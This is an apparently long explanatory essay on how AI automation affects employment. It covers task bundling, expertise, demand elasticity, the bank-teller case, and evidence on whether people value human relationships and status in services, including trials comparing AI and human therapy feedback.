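In Hangzhou, the difficulty of switching between AI and people protects the human agents because they can handle a whole call and the AI cannot. Once AI can handle the whole call acceptably, the same difficulty becomes a reason to leave people out. A strong bundle is therefore not permanent. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can work alone the autonomy threshold, and compares it to the difference between cruise control and a self-driving car. He expects the threshold to be higher for messier jobs, but thinks workers have more to fear from unbundling than from automation as such. If coordination became easy, AI would take more of the tasks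 and leave people with reduced jobs that many others could do, which would push down their pay.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

How badly a job reduced in this way would pay depends on which tasks remain. The proofreader example came from research on old and new job descriptions in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which also compares two American occupations that lost routine work to computers.

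| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

These wages are adjusted for inflation. A score based on the share of routine tasks would have shown a similar risk for both occupations, but their employment and wages moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson attribute this to the tasks that remained after computers took over the others. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and were left with problems that take training to solve. Fewer people could do the job, so those who could do it earned more. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks and were left with counting, weighing and stocking. More people could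 do that job, so employment rose and pay fell.

The explanation depends on a job's tasks being bundled together. In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker has to do every task in the job that is not automated, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation. If a firm could give that task to someone else, automating the simpler tasks would not shut anyone out.

To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and matched the results to employment and wages in 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task required from the words in its description, treating rare words that belong to a particular field as a sign of expertise. Relative to the average, occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment.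 Separately from this effect, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink, as an ordinary task-based forecast would suggest.

The pattern seems solid, but the reason for the fall in employment is less certain. Autor and Thompson attribute it to a shortage of people who could do the harder job. In a footnote, they accept that it is also plausible that clerks became more productive and businesses did not want much more bookkeeping. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming that demand is elastic. Training more clerks would increase employment if the problem is a shortage of skill, but would do little if businesses already have all the bookkeeping they want.

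The effect on the estate advisers therefore depends on whether the software takes over the letters or the tax forms. If it takes over the letters, the remaining work is harder on average, and the firm has to look for people who are good at it. If it takes over the tax forms, the firm can hire people who know nothing about tax, and an adviser who spent years learning the rules may have to accept lower pay to stay.

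### Firms can redraw the job

The discussion so far has assumed that a job's boundaries stay fixed, except that a machine takes over some of its tasks. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms decide which tasks to combine into one job. In the model, a job's wage depends on the task that requires the most expertise, so a firm that also gives that worker simple tasks pays an expert's wage for simple work. But if the firm gives the simple tasks to someone else, that person has to work out what has already happened in the case. Firms set the boundaries between jobs where these two costs balance.

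Suppose an estate adviser costs $60 an hour and a clerk costs $25, and either takes an hour to write a letter to a bank. The adviser already knows the file, but the clerk needs another half an hour to read it. A letter costs $60 from the adviser and $37.50 from the clerk, so the firm employs clerks to write letters. Then AI cuts the writing time to ten minutes. The clerk still has to read the file, so a letter now costs about $17 from the clerk and $10 from the adviser. The firm moves the letters to the adviser and no longer needs clerks to write them.

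In this example the adviser keeps their job and gains a task, while someone else loses theirs. Gans makes the general point that protecting a top job can eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated work. This may partly explain the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but the payroll data do not record who took over the juniors' tasks.

AI can also narrow the adviser's job. If it wrote a good summary of each file, the clerk would need much less time to catch up, and the firm might give the clerk more of the adviser's work without having automated any of that work. Gans expects automation to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it and collect the result. When running the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, the person who has that knowledge tends to take on more tasks.

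Danish employers seem to have reorganized jobs considerably. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* quotes a 2026 paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, who also ran the earlier Danish survey of chatbot use. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and many workers had new tasks, such as overseeing AI or fitting it into existing systems. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could still rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours, for either workers or workplaces.

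### The price elasticity of demand

When a job's tasks are hard to separate (a "strong bundle"), a person stays in the job, but the number of people the firm needs still depends on how demand responds to price.

Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy 2^ε times as much. Each worker produces twice as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2, or 2^(ε−1).

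| Price elasticity | Purchases | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

The same technology therefore cuts employment by 29 percent in one market and raises it by 41 percent in another.

Imas's rule of thumb, that employment grows if elasticity is above 1, assumes that the price falls by as much as productivity rises. The price often falls by less. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, doubling the productivity of labour cuts total costs by a quarter. Even if the firm passes on all of the saving, employment falls by 23 percent at an elasticity of 1.5, and the elasticity has to reach about 2.4 to prevent a fall. A firm with little competition might keep some of the saving as profit, which would be worse for workers. Better quality would help them, since it can attract customers even at the old price.

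Demand can also become less elastic as a product gets cheaper. People may buy much more of it when they can first afford it, but hardly any more once they have enough. In the model of Garicano and colleagues, AI starts to replace labour in weak-bundle occupations only once demand has become sufficiently inelastic. Such an occupation could grow through years of automation and then shrink, even if the kind of automation stayed the same.

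### Bank tellers

The usual historical example of a job that survived automation is the bank teller. The number of tellers rose slightly as automated teller machines (ATMs) spread. Econlife (2015) gives the economist James Bessen's figures for 1985 to 2002, when ATMs increased from 60,000 to 352,000 and tellers from 500,000 to 527,000. Conversable Economist (2015) recounts that an American bank first installed an ATM in 1969, and that President Obama was still using ATMs in 2011 to illustrate how technology displaces workers.

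Bessen's explanation is that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In the version of this account on ATM Marketplace, a trade website, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. These figures do not quite explain the result, because together they imply a 7 percent fall in urban tellers. With no new branches, the fall would have been 35 percent.

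The story that ATMs created the new branches has bigger problems. Hannan and Hanweck (2008), in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, also report a fall from about 20 to 13 employees per urban branch, but they count all of a commercial bank's employees at a branch, not just its tellers. They found that the number of commercial bank branches rose by 39 percent between 1988 and 2006. Savings associations, a separate kind of American lender, closed many of their branches over the same period, and the rise for both kinds of lender together was only 12 percent. The American population grew by 21 percent between 1988 and 2005 and real disposable income by nearly 66 percent, so banks would probably have wanted more branches even without ATMs. States had also been relaxing laws that limited branching.

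Hannan and Hanweck thought that technology was the main reason branches got smaller, although they could not measure it directly. They also found that branches shrank most where their number grew most, which fits Bessen's account. ATMs probably helped make small branches worth opening, but they do not account for all the teller jobs that survived.

With machines dispensing much of the cash, banks could use tellers more for selling products and dealing with customers. The University of Michigan's Ford School mentions some evidence that banks also hired more graduates as tellers and paid them more, as Autor and Thompson's framework would predict for a job that has lost its simpler tasks.

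Teller employment declined later, and ATMs were not the main cause. According to Fortune (2026), an ATM automated a task, while mobile banking largely automated the whole trip to the bank. In 2007, 36 percent of customers said a branch was their main way of banking, and by 2025 only 9 percent did. The number of American branches peaked at more than 90,000 in about 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to the Richmond Fed. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, and job advertisements by almost two-thirds. There were 339,200 tellers in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035, partly because newer ATMs can do more and one teller can serve several branches by video.

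People who cite bank tellers as reassurance usually end their account in the early 2000s. Until then, ATMs had taken over part of the teller's job, but customers still wanted to visit branches, so the teller's other tasks kept their value. A phone can make those tasks less valuable by giving customers less reason to come in, even if it answers questions less well than a teller does. Forecasters who look for machines that can do a job's remaining tasks can miss this, because those tasks may lose their value without anyone automating them.

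### Jobs with few tasks

If having many connected tasks protects a job, having few should put it at risk. Imas thinks a truck driver may be in more danger than a management consultant, even though by the usual measures only the consultant is highly exposed to language models. A consultant does research, analyses data, makes presentations, coordinates a team and looks after clients. If AI takes over the analysis, someone still has to do the rest. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. According to Imas, a long-haul driver's work is mostly moving the truck safely from one place to another, while other people handle the logistics and the loading.

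Employers also have more reason to invest in automating a job with one main task. Imas imagines that automating one task costs a firm $10 million. Suppose the firm has 100 employees who cost it $80,000 a year each. If the task is their whole job, automating it saves $8 million a year and the investment pays for itself in 15 months. If it is one of 20 equal tasks, automating it saves at most 5 percent of their time, or $400,000 a year, and the investment takes 25 years to pay off. The machine could be equally capable in both cases. An exposure score measures what a technology can do, not the employer's incentive to use it, so it can understate the risk to a job with one main task that machines are only just learning to do.

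Self-driving trucks are already on the road. Imas mentions Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics, which run pilots and commercial services on a limited set of routes. He makes a similar argument about warehouse work such as picking, packing and sorting. Some firms outside the United States have automated this work so fully that their warehouses run around the clock with very few people.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it depends on how one counts tasks. Long-haul drivers also inspect their vehicles, check that loads are secure and deal with breakdowns. Listing all these tasks makes the job look much safer from automation than listing only "driving". But the job's survival depends on whether the firm still needs a person in the cab once the truck can drive itself. If depot staff can do the inspections and a repair service can deal with breakdowns, the bundle is weak however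 many tasks it contains. If not, a driver may have to stay on board. Trucking companies could also use self-driving trucks between motorway depots and human drivers on the local roads at either end. That would remove many long-haul jobs and create some shorter-distance ones, so the effect on total driving jobs would again depend partly on how much more freight customers sent.

### When the last bottleneck goes

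A reader's comment beneath Imas's essay argues that a job might disappear abruptly once only one of its tasks needs a person. While many tasks still need a person, a firm gains little by automating any one of them. But other firms and AI developers may automate most of the same tasks for their own purposes, and when only one human task is left, automating it saves the whole wage. The commenter therefore predicts that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable before their value suddenly falls.

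The O-ring model can produce this pattern. In the four-task example, suppose machines do three tasks at quality θ and the worker spends all their time on the fourth, at a quality of 4. Output is 4θ³. If a machine also does the fourth task, output is θ⁴. The worker adds the difference between the two, ignoring the cost of the machines and any fall in the price of the output.

| Machine quality (θ) | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | What the worker adds |
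|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

As the machines' quality rises from 1 to 3, the worker becomes nine times as valuable, because better work on the other three tasks multiplies the value of the fourth. After that, the machines start to catch up on the last task too, and at quality 4 the worker adds nothing. Rising pay in an occupation that uses a lot of AI is therefore weak evidence that the occupation is safe. Gans adds that pay becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the worker may be more productive than ever while the employer's alternative to keeping them has improved.

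Real jobs are much less certain to end this way. The example assumes that machines improve at every task at the same rate, but AI is still much better at some tasks than others, and a firm may take years to trust it with the last one. Teller jobs declined gradually, as customers changed their habits and banks closed branches one at a time. Office jobs may not decline as gradually, because a firm may already have AI doing most of the tasks and could add the last one with a software update.

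## What does a relationship with a person add to a service?

A firm that could automate every task in a job may still keep the worker if its customers want to deal with a person. Relational value is what a buyer gains from a relationship with the provider, such as trust, attention, care or being known. Whether a machine could supply it depends on what the relationship is for.

A relationship can be a means to a result. For example, a pupil may work harder for a teacher she knows, and so learn more. A machine might get her to work just as hard in another way, such as by choosing better exercises. But a relationship can also be part of what the buyer wants. Someone who is frightened in hospital may want another person to sit with them. That company is a human-intrinsic good, meaning one that by definition requires a person, so a machine can't supply it, however capable it becomes.

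We can tell which kind of value is at stake by asking what the customer would miss if a machine achieved every other result just as well. Suppose an estate adviser meets a bereaved family to talk through their choices. If the family only want to avoid decisions they will regret, they lose nothing by using software that helps them do that equally well. But if they also want to sit down with someone who understands what the death meant to them, they lose that with software, even if they make all the same decisions.

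We can conclude very little about employment from the definition. A machine cannot provide a person's company, but the family may not think that company is worth an extra $500, or may find a well-spoken machine a good enough substitute.

### Teaching, nursing, therapy and management

Most jobs that people call relational involve both kinds of value, in very different proportions. In teaching, the relationship is largely a means to other results. Teachers use connection to engage reluctant pupils, and doctors use it to persuade nervous patients, according to a National Catholic Reporter review of research by the sociologist Allison Pugh. An adult studying for an accountancy exam would probably miss little if software taught the course equally well. But the parents of a five-year-old may also want an adult who is fond of their child.

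Nursing is more mixed. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, summarises Garicano's view that a nurse's thinking is fused with social, physical and relational work. Giving the right drug and persuading a patient to take it are both results, but staying with a patient through a bad night may be worth something in itself. However, patients rarely pay nurses. Hospitals or insurers do, and they pay mainly for treatment. So even if patients value nurses' company highly, that may have little effect on how many nurses a hospital employs.

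People usually go to therapy to get better, so the relationship is again mainly a means to that end. Researchers measure it as the therapeutic alliance, the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. But some patients may want a person to listen to them whether or not their symptoms improve.

Management fits the distinction least well, because no customer buys a relationship with a manager. A firm pays managers to make decisions and get people to carry them out. Staff may work harder for a manager they respect, which makes the relationship a means to a result, but they may also refuse to accept certain decisions unless a person makes them.

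Contact with people does not create relational value on its own. A receptionist handles different visitors and requests all day, but Garicano thinks a kiosk could still replace the receptionist because the work demands little thought. Another reason is probably that most visitors only want to find the right room.

### Connective labour

Pugh, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, carried out about 100 interviews for her book *The Last Human Job*, mainly with therapists, doctors and teachers, but also with some of the people they serve and with designers of AI systems. She also spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory, according to La Vie des idées' *The Irreducible Link*. She calls the work that therapists, doctors and teachers have in common connective labour, which means "seeing" another person and reflecting that understanding back to them.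 Public Books' *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together* describes this work as collaborative. A doctor, for example, succeeds at it only if the patient feels seen.

Jacobin's *Capital Is Degrading Connective Labor* (2025) retells the book's opening case. Erin Nash, an apprentice hospital chaplain, was with a patient who was screaming with fear and rage because he was about to have a breathing tube inserted. She offered him her hand, and he pulled her close and clung to her until he had calmed himself. The relationship was partly a means of calming him, since a calmer patient is easier to treat, and a sedative might have had the same effect. But he later thanked her for connecting with him, which a sedative would not have done.

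Pugh argues that employers are eroding this work. The Social Science Research Council's description of the book lists the causes as less time with each person, new priorities set by data and metrics, and standardised practices. For example, a doctor who must get through a fixed list of questions has less chance to ask why a patient hesitated, and asking does not help the doctor meet a target for patients seen per hour.

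An employer can remove much of the relational value from a job before automating it. A call-centre agent who has to read from a script gives callers little that software reading the same script could not. The company then loses few customers by replacing the agent, although callers might have valued an agent who was free to listen. Some firms have instead encouraged conversation. The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo, for example, introduced a "chat checkout", where shoppers could talk to the cashier, to reduce loneliness among older customers.

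Pugh's research is good evidence of what the work involves, but weaker evidence that it needs a person. She argues that a machine cannot do it, but her concept of the work, as the Social Science Research Council describes it, includes people recognizing each other's humanity. If that is part of the definition, a machine cannot do the work by definition, and her 300 hours of observation could not have shown otherwise. Her interviews are also limited evidence of whether customers would miss that recognition, because most were with people who provide the service.

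### Trust, accountability and authority

A family that hires an estate adviser usually can't check the tax forms, so it has to trust the adviser. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that trust saves people a lot of trouble but is hard to buy, because "if you have to buy it, you already have some doubts". Garicano, who quotes him in Silicon Continent, takes trust to mean expecting that the other party will lose its reputation if it cheats, and will still be around to suffer for it. On this view, people would not trust a machine more just because it made fewer mistakes.

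Reputation matters more once one side has committed itself. Elon Musk's company xAI could have built its Colossus data centre somewhere other than Memphis, but once it had spent billions on the building there, the city could and did demand concessions. Garicano argues that a human manager has a reputation with people who expect to deal with her again, and that an AI agent has none.

Someone also has to settle what a contract leaves open. A building contract may fix the completion date without covering what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore call the authority to decide such matters residual decision rights. Garicano thinks that whoever holds these rights must know things that colleagues are reluctant to share because doing so would weaken their own bargaining position. In his view, the holder must also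 be someone others can sue, sack or blame, and must make the decision legitimate, which is how he explains the number of meetings in organisations. People will accept a decision they dislike if the process seems fair and the person who made it has to answer for it.

This argument doesn't assume that people make better decisions than AI. But much of it depends on legal arrangements, which could change. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the necessary standing. The company registries, professional licences and courts that support human managers took centuries to build, and he says AI has no equivalents.

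Liability is probably the easiest part to change. Clients can't sue software, but they can sue the company that runs it, and legislators could make that company pay for any mistake in the tax forms and carry insurance. A family might then be better protected than they are with an adviser who has few assets. Legislators could also repeal a rule requiring a licensed person to sign the forms. Even if they kept it, the rule would save few jobs if one adviser could sign for work that used to take fifty.

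Trust in Garicano's sense may not need a person either. A large AI company, like an established bank, has a reputation to lose and expects to be in business tomorrow. A family could trust the company behind the software as they now trust the firm behind the adviser.

Legitimacy is harder to create by law. A government could allow software to choose which employees lose their jobs, but it could not make those employees accept the choice as fair. People's views may change with experience, though, and they already accept some automatic decisions, such as who goes first at a traffic light. Blame is partly legal and partly personal. A company can pay compensation, but some people who have been wronged also want an apology from the person responsible, and no change in liability law would remove that wish.

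### The same words from a person and from a machine

A preference for human providers is hard to measure in ordinary services, because people and machines usually do the work differently. With written messages, experimenters can keep the words the same and change only who readers think wrote them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies of this kind by Rubin and colleagues (2025), with 6,282 participants. Participants found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

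*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compares chatbot and doctors' replies to medical questions, varying both who wrote each reply and who participants thought wrote it. Chatbot replies scored an average of 3.25 for empathy and doctors' replies 2.60, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.56, measured in standard deviations). Participants also gave higher scores to replies they thought came from a doctor, whoever had written them, and this effect was large. Chatbot replies that participants thought a doctor had written scored highest.

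The two findings are compatible because, as *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains, one is a judgement about the reply and the other a judgement about its source. The two effects can also cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the replies were labelled accurately. The belief that a person had replied was worth about as much as the AI's better wording, so people can value a human source but not enough to outweigh a better machine.

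Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI, and can choose between them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants imagine distressing events, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. One of the studies also used happy events. Each time, participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would reply, received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale.

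| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in empathy or quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 points |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 points |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and others selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 points |

Participants made 16 or 20 choices each, so most had many chances to notice that they liked the AI replies better, but on average they still chose the human more often. In a fourth study, participants described events from their own lives. Across all four studies, people chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website. The preference was consistent but not strong, since choosing at random would give 50 percent, and participants didn't have to pay to choose the human.

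How long the preference lasts will depend partly on the reason for it. People may value the trouble another person has taken over them, or they may assume that a machine's reply will be worse and rate it lower. That assumption should weaken as people get used to good replies from machines, but a wish for another person's care might not. One result from the second study fits the explanation that people value human effort. Each additional point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 point higher for human replies, but only 0.59 points higher for AI replies. However, participants may have assumed that more effort went into the replies they liked.

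These experiments also leave out most of what people mean by a relationship, because participants received only single messages from strangers. Being known by someone over several years could be much more valuable.

### Trials of AI in therapy

Trials of AI in therapy mostly measure whether patients improve, so they test the relationship as a means to that end. The most informative one, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), used deception to separate the effect of who wrote the feedback from the effect of who patients thought wrote it. It studied 263 Swedish adults, most of whom took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to test anxious thoughts and face situations they fear.

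Four groups received weekly written feedback on their exercises, two from therapists and two from an OpenAI model. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the other. A psychologist checked every AI message before it went out and never needed to change one. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth stayed on a waiting list.

Before treatment, 74 percent of people rated the course as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. After treatment, average anxiety scores had fallen from about 40 out of 68 to the twenties with both kinds of feedback. The estimated difference was 1.15 points in the therapists' favour (d = 0.10), too small to distinguish from chance. What the researchers had told patients about the source of the feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms or their ratings of the therapeutic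 alliance. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that some patients wrote back to AI feedback that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

The trial doesn't establish that AI feedback is as good as a therapist's. The researchers had decided in advance to call it no worse only if they could rule out a gap of more than 3.32 points, but their data were compatible with a gap of up to 5.91. They had planned to recruit 480 people, and only 96 of the 176 who received feedback completed the final anxiety questionnaire. The deception also only partly worked. Patients who received AI feedback under a therapist's name rated the chance that a human had written it at 35 out of 100 on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of being sure that a person is there.

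The group that received no feedback also makes the result harder to interpret. Its final score averaged 24.4, compared with 26.2 for the groups with feedback. If feedback adds little to this course, it hardly matters who writes it. That would weaken the case for involving therapists in the course, but it would not show that AI had reproduced what they do. The comparison is uncertain because only 20 of the 44 people in the group without feedback provided final data.

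A guide can also help by keeping people in treatment. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites dropout rates of up to 96 percent for digital treatments without human guidance. In the Swedish trial, 48 of the 88 patients with AI feedback completed the final questionnaire, the same number as with human feedback.

In a larger trial, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Over 12 weeks, average anxiety on a 21-point scale fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with the chatbot, but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 both with group therapy and on the waiting list. The chatbot clearly did better on anxiety, but the group therapy worked no better than waiting, so the result is weak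 evidence of how the chatbot would compare with good human treatment. On depression, the difference between the chatbot and group therapy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Lonely students used the chatbot about twice as much as those who were not lonely. This suggests that a machine can meet some of the need for company, at least for people who lack it elsewhere. Patients can also form something like an alliance with a chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot in a trial of 210 American adults. The 106 who used it reported trusting it about as much as they would a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

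*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools results from earlier trials and finds a moderate benefit for depression (d = −0.40, from ten studies) but almost none for anxiety (d = −0.03, from eight).

This evidence makes it risky to assume that the relationship will protect therapists' jobs when patients mainly want their symptoms to improve. But when Hlynsson and colleagues asked participants which kind of feedback they would choose, 49 percent preferred a human, 13 percent preferred AI and 37 percent had no preference. Even if therapists stay involved, fewer may be needed. Therapists on such courses spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, stresses that the trial did not show that AI can replace psychologists. He next wants to study whether psychologists can help more patients by approving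 AI drafts.

### When customers would rather not deal with a person

The Swedish patients had social anxiety, so they were unusually afraid of being judged. *Anna vs. Judith*, which reports a trial of two AI therapies for the same condition, suggests that patients may disclose more to an AI because they know it cannot judge them. Even a skilled human therapist may therefore be at a disadvantage with these patients.

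Some customers prefer to avoid a human provider when a purchase is embarrassing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, analysed 241,517 parcel deliveries at 32 Chinese university campuses where customers could choose a human courier or a robot vehicle. Robots handled 57 percent of the deliveries. Customers were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when the parcel contained sex toys, condoms or lingerie. They were 1.6 points less likely to choose it in bad weather, perhaps because they trusted a person more to cope with rain or snow. These choices are better evidence than a survey because customers faced real delivery fees. But customers have hardly any relationship with a courier to give up, so the same people might still want a human doctor for an embarrassing illness.

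Jana Holthöwer, a marketing researcher at the University of Groningen, has found that people feel less judged by robots when they buy stigmatised products, admit mistakes or receive corrections. Criticism from a robot is less threatening than criticism from a person, but praise from a robot also carries less weight, probably because people don't think the robot has an opinion of them. Holthöwer also found that people follow a robot's advice more readily when it is relaying the advice from a human, because they then feel answerable to someone.

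The preference for a human provider varies between tasks within a single job. A family might want to talk to the estate adviser about their father's last wishes but prefer to tell a machine about his gambling debts.

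## Why would being served by a person confer status?

Customers who would hide an embarrassing purchase from a human courier may still want their neighbours to see that they have a human chauffeur. In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) follow the philosopher Joseph Heath in treating status as an informal system of ranking based on comparisons between individuals. Status value is the social rank, exclusivity or prestige a buyer gains from being served by a person or owning something a person made. Unlike relational value, it depends on people other than the buyer and the provider. On a desert island, a patient could still want a nurse's company, but having a chauffeur would bring no status because nobody else would be there to see it.

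A human provider could raise a buyer's status in at least four ways. The buyer may enjoy feeling superior to the person who serves them, as a diner might when a waiter defers to them. They may enjoy having what others want and cannot get, such as the last table on a Saturday night. They may want to show that they can use up other people's time, for example by keeping a full-time cook for two dinners a week. Or they may gain prestige by association with the provider, as when parents mention that their daughter's tutor also taught a prince.

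Experiments directly support the idea that people want exclusivity, although they tested goods rather than services. Research on luxury services gives some support to the idea that people want to feel superior. The explanations based on displaying human time and on borrowed prestige still rest mainly on argument.

### Veblen's servants and Hirsch's positional goods

The economist Thorstein Veblen gave the classic account in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He used the term "conspicuous consumption" for buying things mainly to influence how others see the buyer, and servants in rich households served a similar purpose. A footman who stood about in livery produced very little. Veblen thought he was kept idle to display his master's wealth, because only a rich master could afford to waste an able-bodied man's time. He called this "vicarious leisure", since the footman was idle on his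 master's behalf.

Veblen explained the appeal of handmade goods in much the same way. A hand-wrought silver spoon cost $10 to $20, while a machine-made aluminium one cost perhaps 10 to 20 cents and might work just as well. In his view, people admired handwork largely because it was wasteful. By that reasoning, a cheap and capable robot would be a poor replacement for a footman. But Veblen's theory requires only visible expense, which a household could display with gold taps instead of footmen.

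Because rank is relative, one person can rise only if someone else falls. Veblen concluded that making everyone richer could never satisfy the desire for wealth. Unlike the appetite for food, the desire to outdo other people has no limit.

In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch described how positional goods affect a growing economy. The supply of these goods is limited for physical or social reasons, so who gets them depends on who is richer than whom. Van Gogh's paintings are an extreme case. If everybody's income doubles, the number of paintings stays the same and the same people can outbid the rest, so the main effect is a higher price. Factories can make more of most other things, which therefore become cheaper by comparison.

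Human time is limited in a similar way. Suppose 100 people each spend 30 hours a week serving one another. That makes 3,000 hours of service, or an average of 30 hours per person. If one of them receives 300 hours, the other 99 receive an average of about 27. Becoming richer would not give these people more hours to share, so most of them could never have a staff.

### The "all you can want machine"

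The economist Vincenzo Alfano and the political philosopher Pietro Maffettone imagine an "all you can want machine" that supplies any good, and most services, at no cost. They argue that even then, the desire for status would keep people in work.

At first only some people have the machine. Labour becomes expensive compared with what the machine makes, and Alfano and Maffettone accept that demand for labour may fall. Then everyone gets a machine, perhaps because the machines can copy themselves or a government hands them out, and the price of everything the machines make drops to zero.

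Goods that everyone can get for free don't confer status. Alfano and Maffettone give the example of a Prada trainer that sells for €870 and, they say, differs from a much cheaper shoe only in its logo. Once anyone can get a perfect copy for free, wearing the trainer won't set anyone apart. People who care about status will then need something else that is scarce, and human time will still be scarce because everyone has only 24 hours in a day. Those people will want versions of goods and services that take up human time, which will create work for the people who provide them.

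The workers would mostly want other people's time in return, since there would be little point in offering them goods they could get for free. A cook might want violin lessons from a violinist who wants a gardener, while the gardener wants a portrait. Bartering for all this would be very awkward, so Alfano and Maffettone expect money and labour markets to survive.

Their safest premise is that people will go on caring about status. They cite a 2015 review of the psychological evidence, which concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. Status affects people's long-term well-being and health, people pursue it for its own sake, and the desire for it appears across cultures. Wanting status need not be vanity, because people treat those of high rank better.

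People can pursue status without buying things or hiring anyone, for example through chess ratings, political office or a large online following. Alfano and Maffettone assume that consumption will remain an important way to display rank, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. They accept that its present role may have something to do with capitalism. They also recount Veblen's view that the rich once displayed their rank mainly through leisure and only later through consumption. If he is right, the way people display rank could change again in a world where goods are free.

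Human time also has to remain hard to imitate. Alfano and Maffettone accept that their argument would fail if machines could replicate human beings, but a much cruder imitation might be enough to undermine it. A footman only has to look human to impress dinner guests. The British shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt offers embroidered initials that make shirts look handmade when they aren't. Alfano and Maffettone cite this as evidence that people value handwork, which seems right, but it also suggests that a machine can fake the signs of handwork quite cheaply.

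The last difficulty is that everyone has the same 24 hours. If people always traded service hour for hour, nobody could receive more than they gave, and having servants would not raise anyone above the rest. Service can show rank only if some people's time is worth more than others'. For example, a celebrated violinist might exchange one hour of lessons for ten hours of gardening. Alfano and Maffettone expect this kind of inequality because some skills will be in greater demand. In their world, people with the most sought-after skills could have servants, and many others would have to serve for longer than anyone served them.

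### Having what others cannot have

The best evidence on any of these motives comes from *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023). They propose that people want something more if others want it and can't have it. In their model, an object's value to its owner is *v* + α*g*, where *v* is what the object is worth to the owner for its own sake and α is how much the owner enjoys other people's unmet desire. Among the people who can't have the object, *g* is how much more than *v* it would be worth to the person who wants it most, or zero if none of them wants it more than the owner does. Suppose a T-shirt is worth $4 to its owner for its own sake and would be worth $7 to someone who can't get one. If α is 0.5, the owner values it at $4 + 0.5 × $3, or $5.50.

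They tested this in four experiments with real purchases.

| Study | Participants | Item | Exclusion | Effect on bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | Custom T-shirt | Some of the group barred at random | Median rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 2 | 274 | Custom T-shirt, sold by auction | Some of the group barred at random | Average rose by $0.78, from about $1.12 |
| 3 | 446 | Art print | One, two or three others at risk of being barred | Average rose by $0.68 from one to three, among bidders told that the others wanted it at least as much |
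| 4 | 100 | Art print | 40 percent barred at random | Median rose from $4 to $6 |

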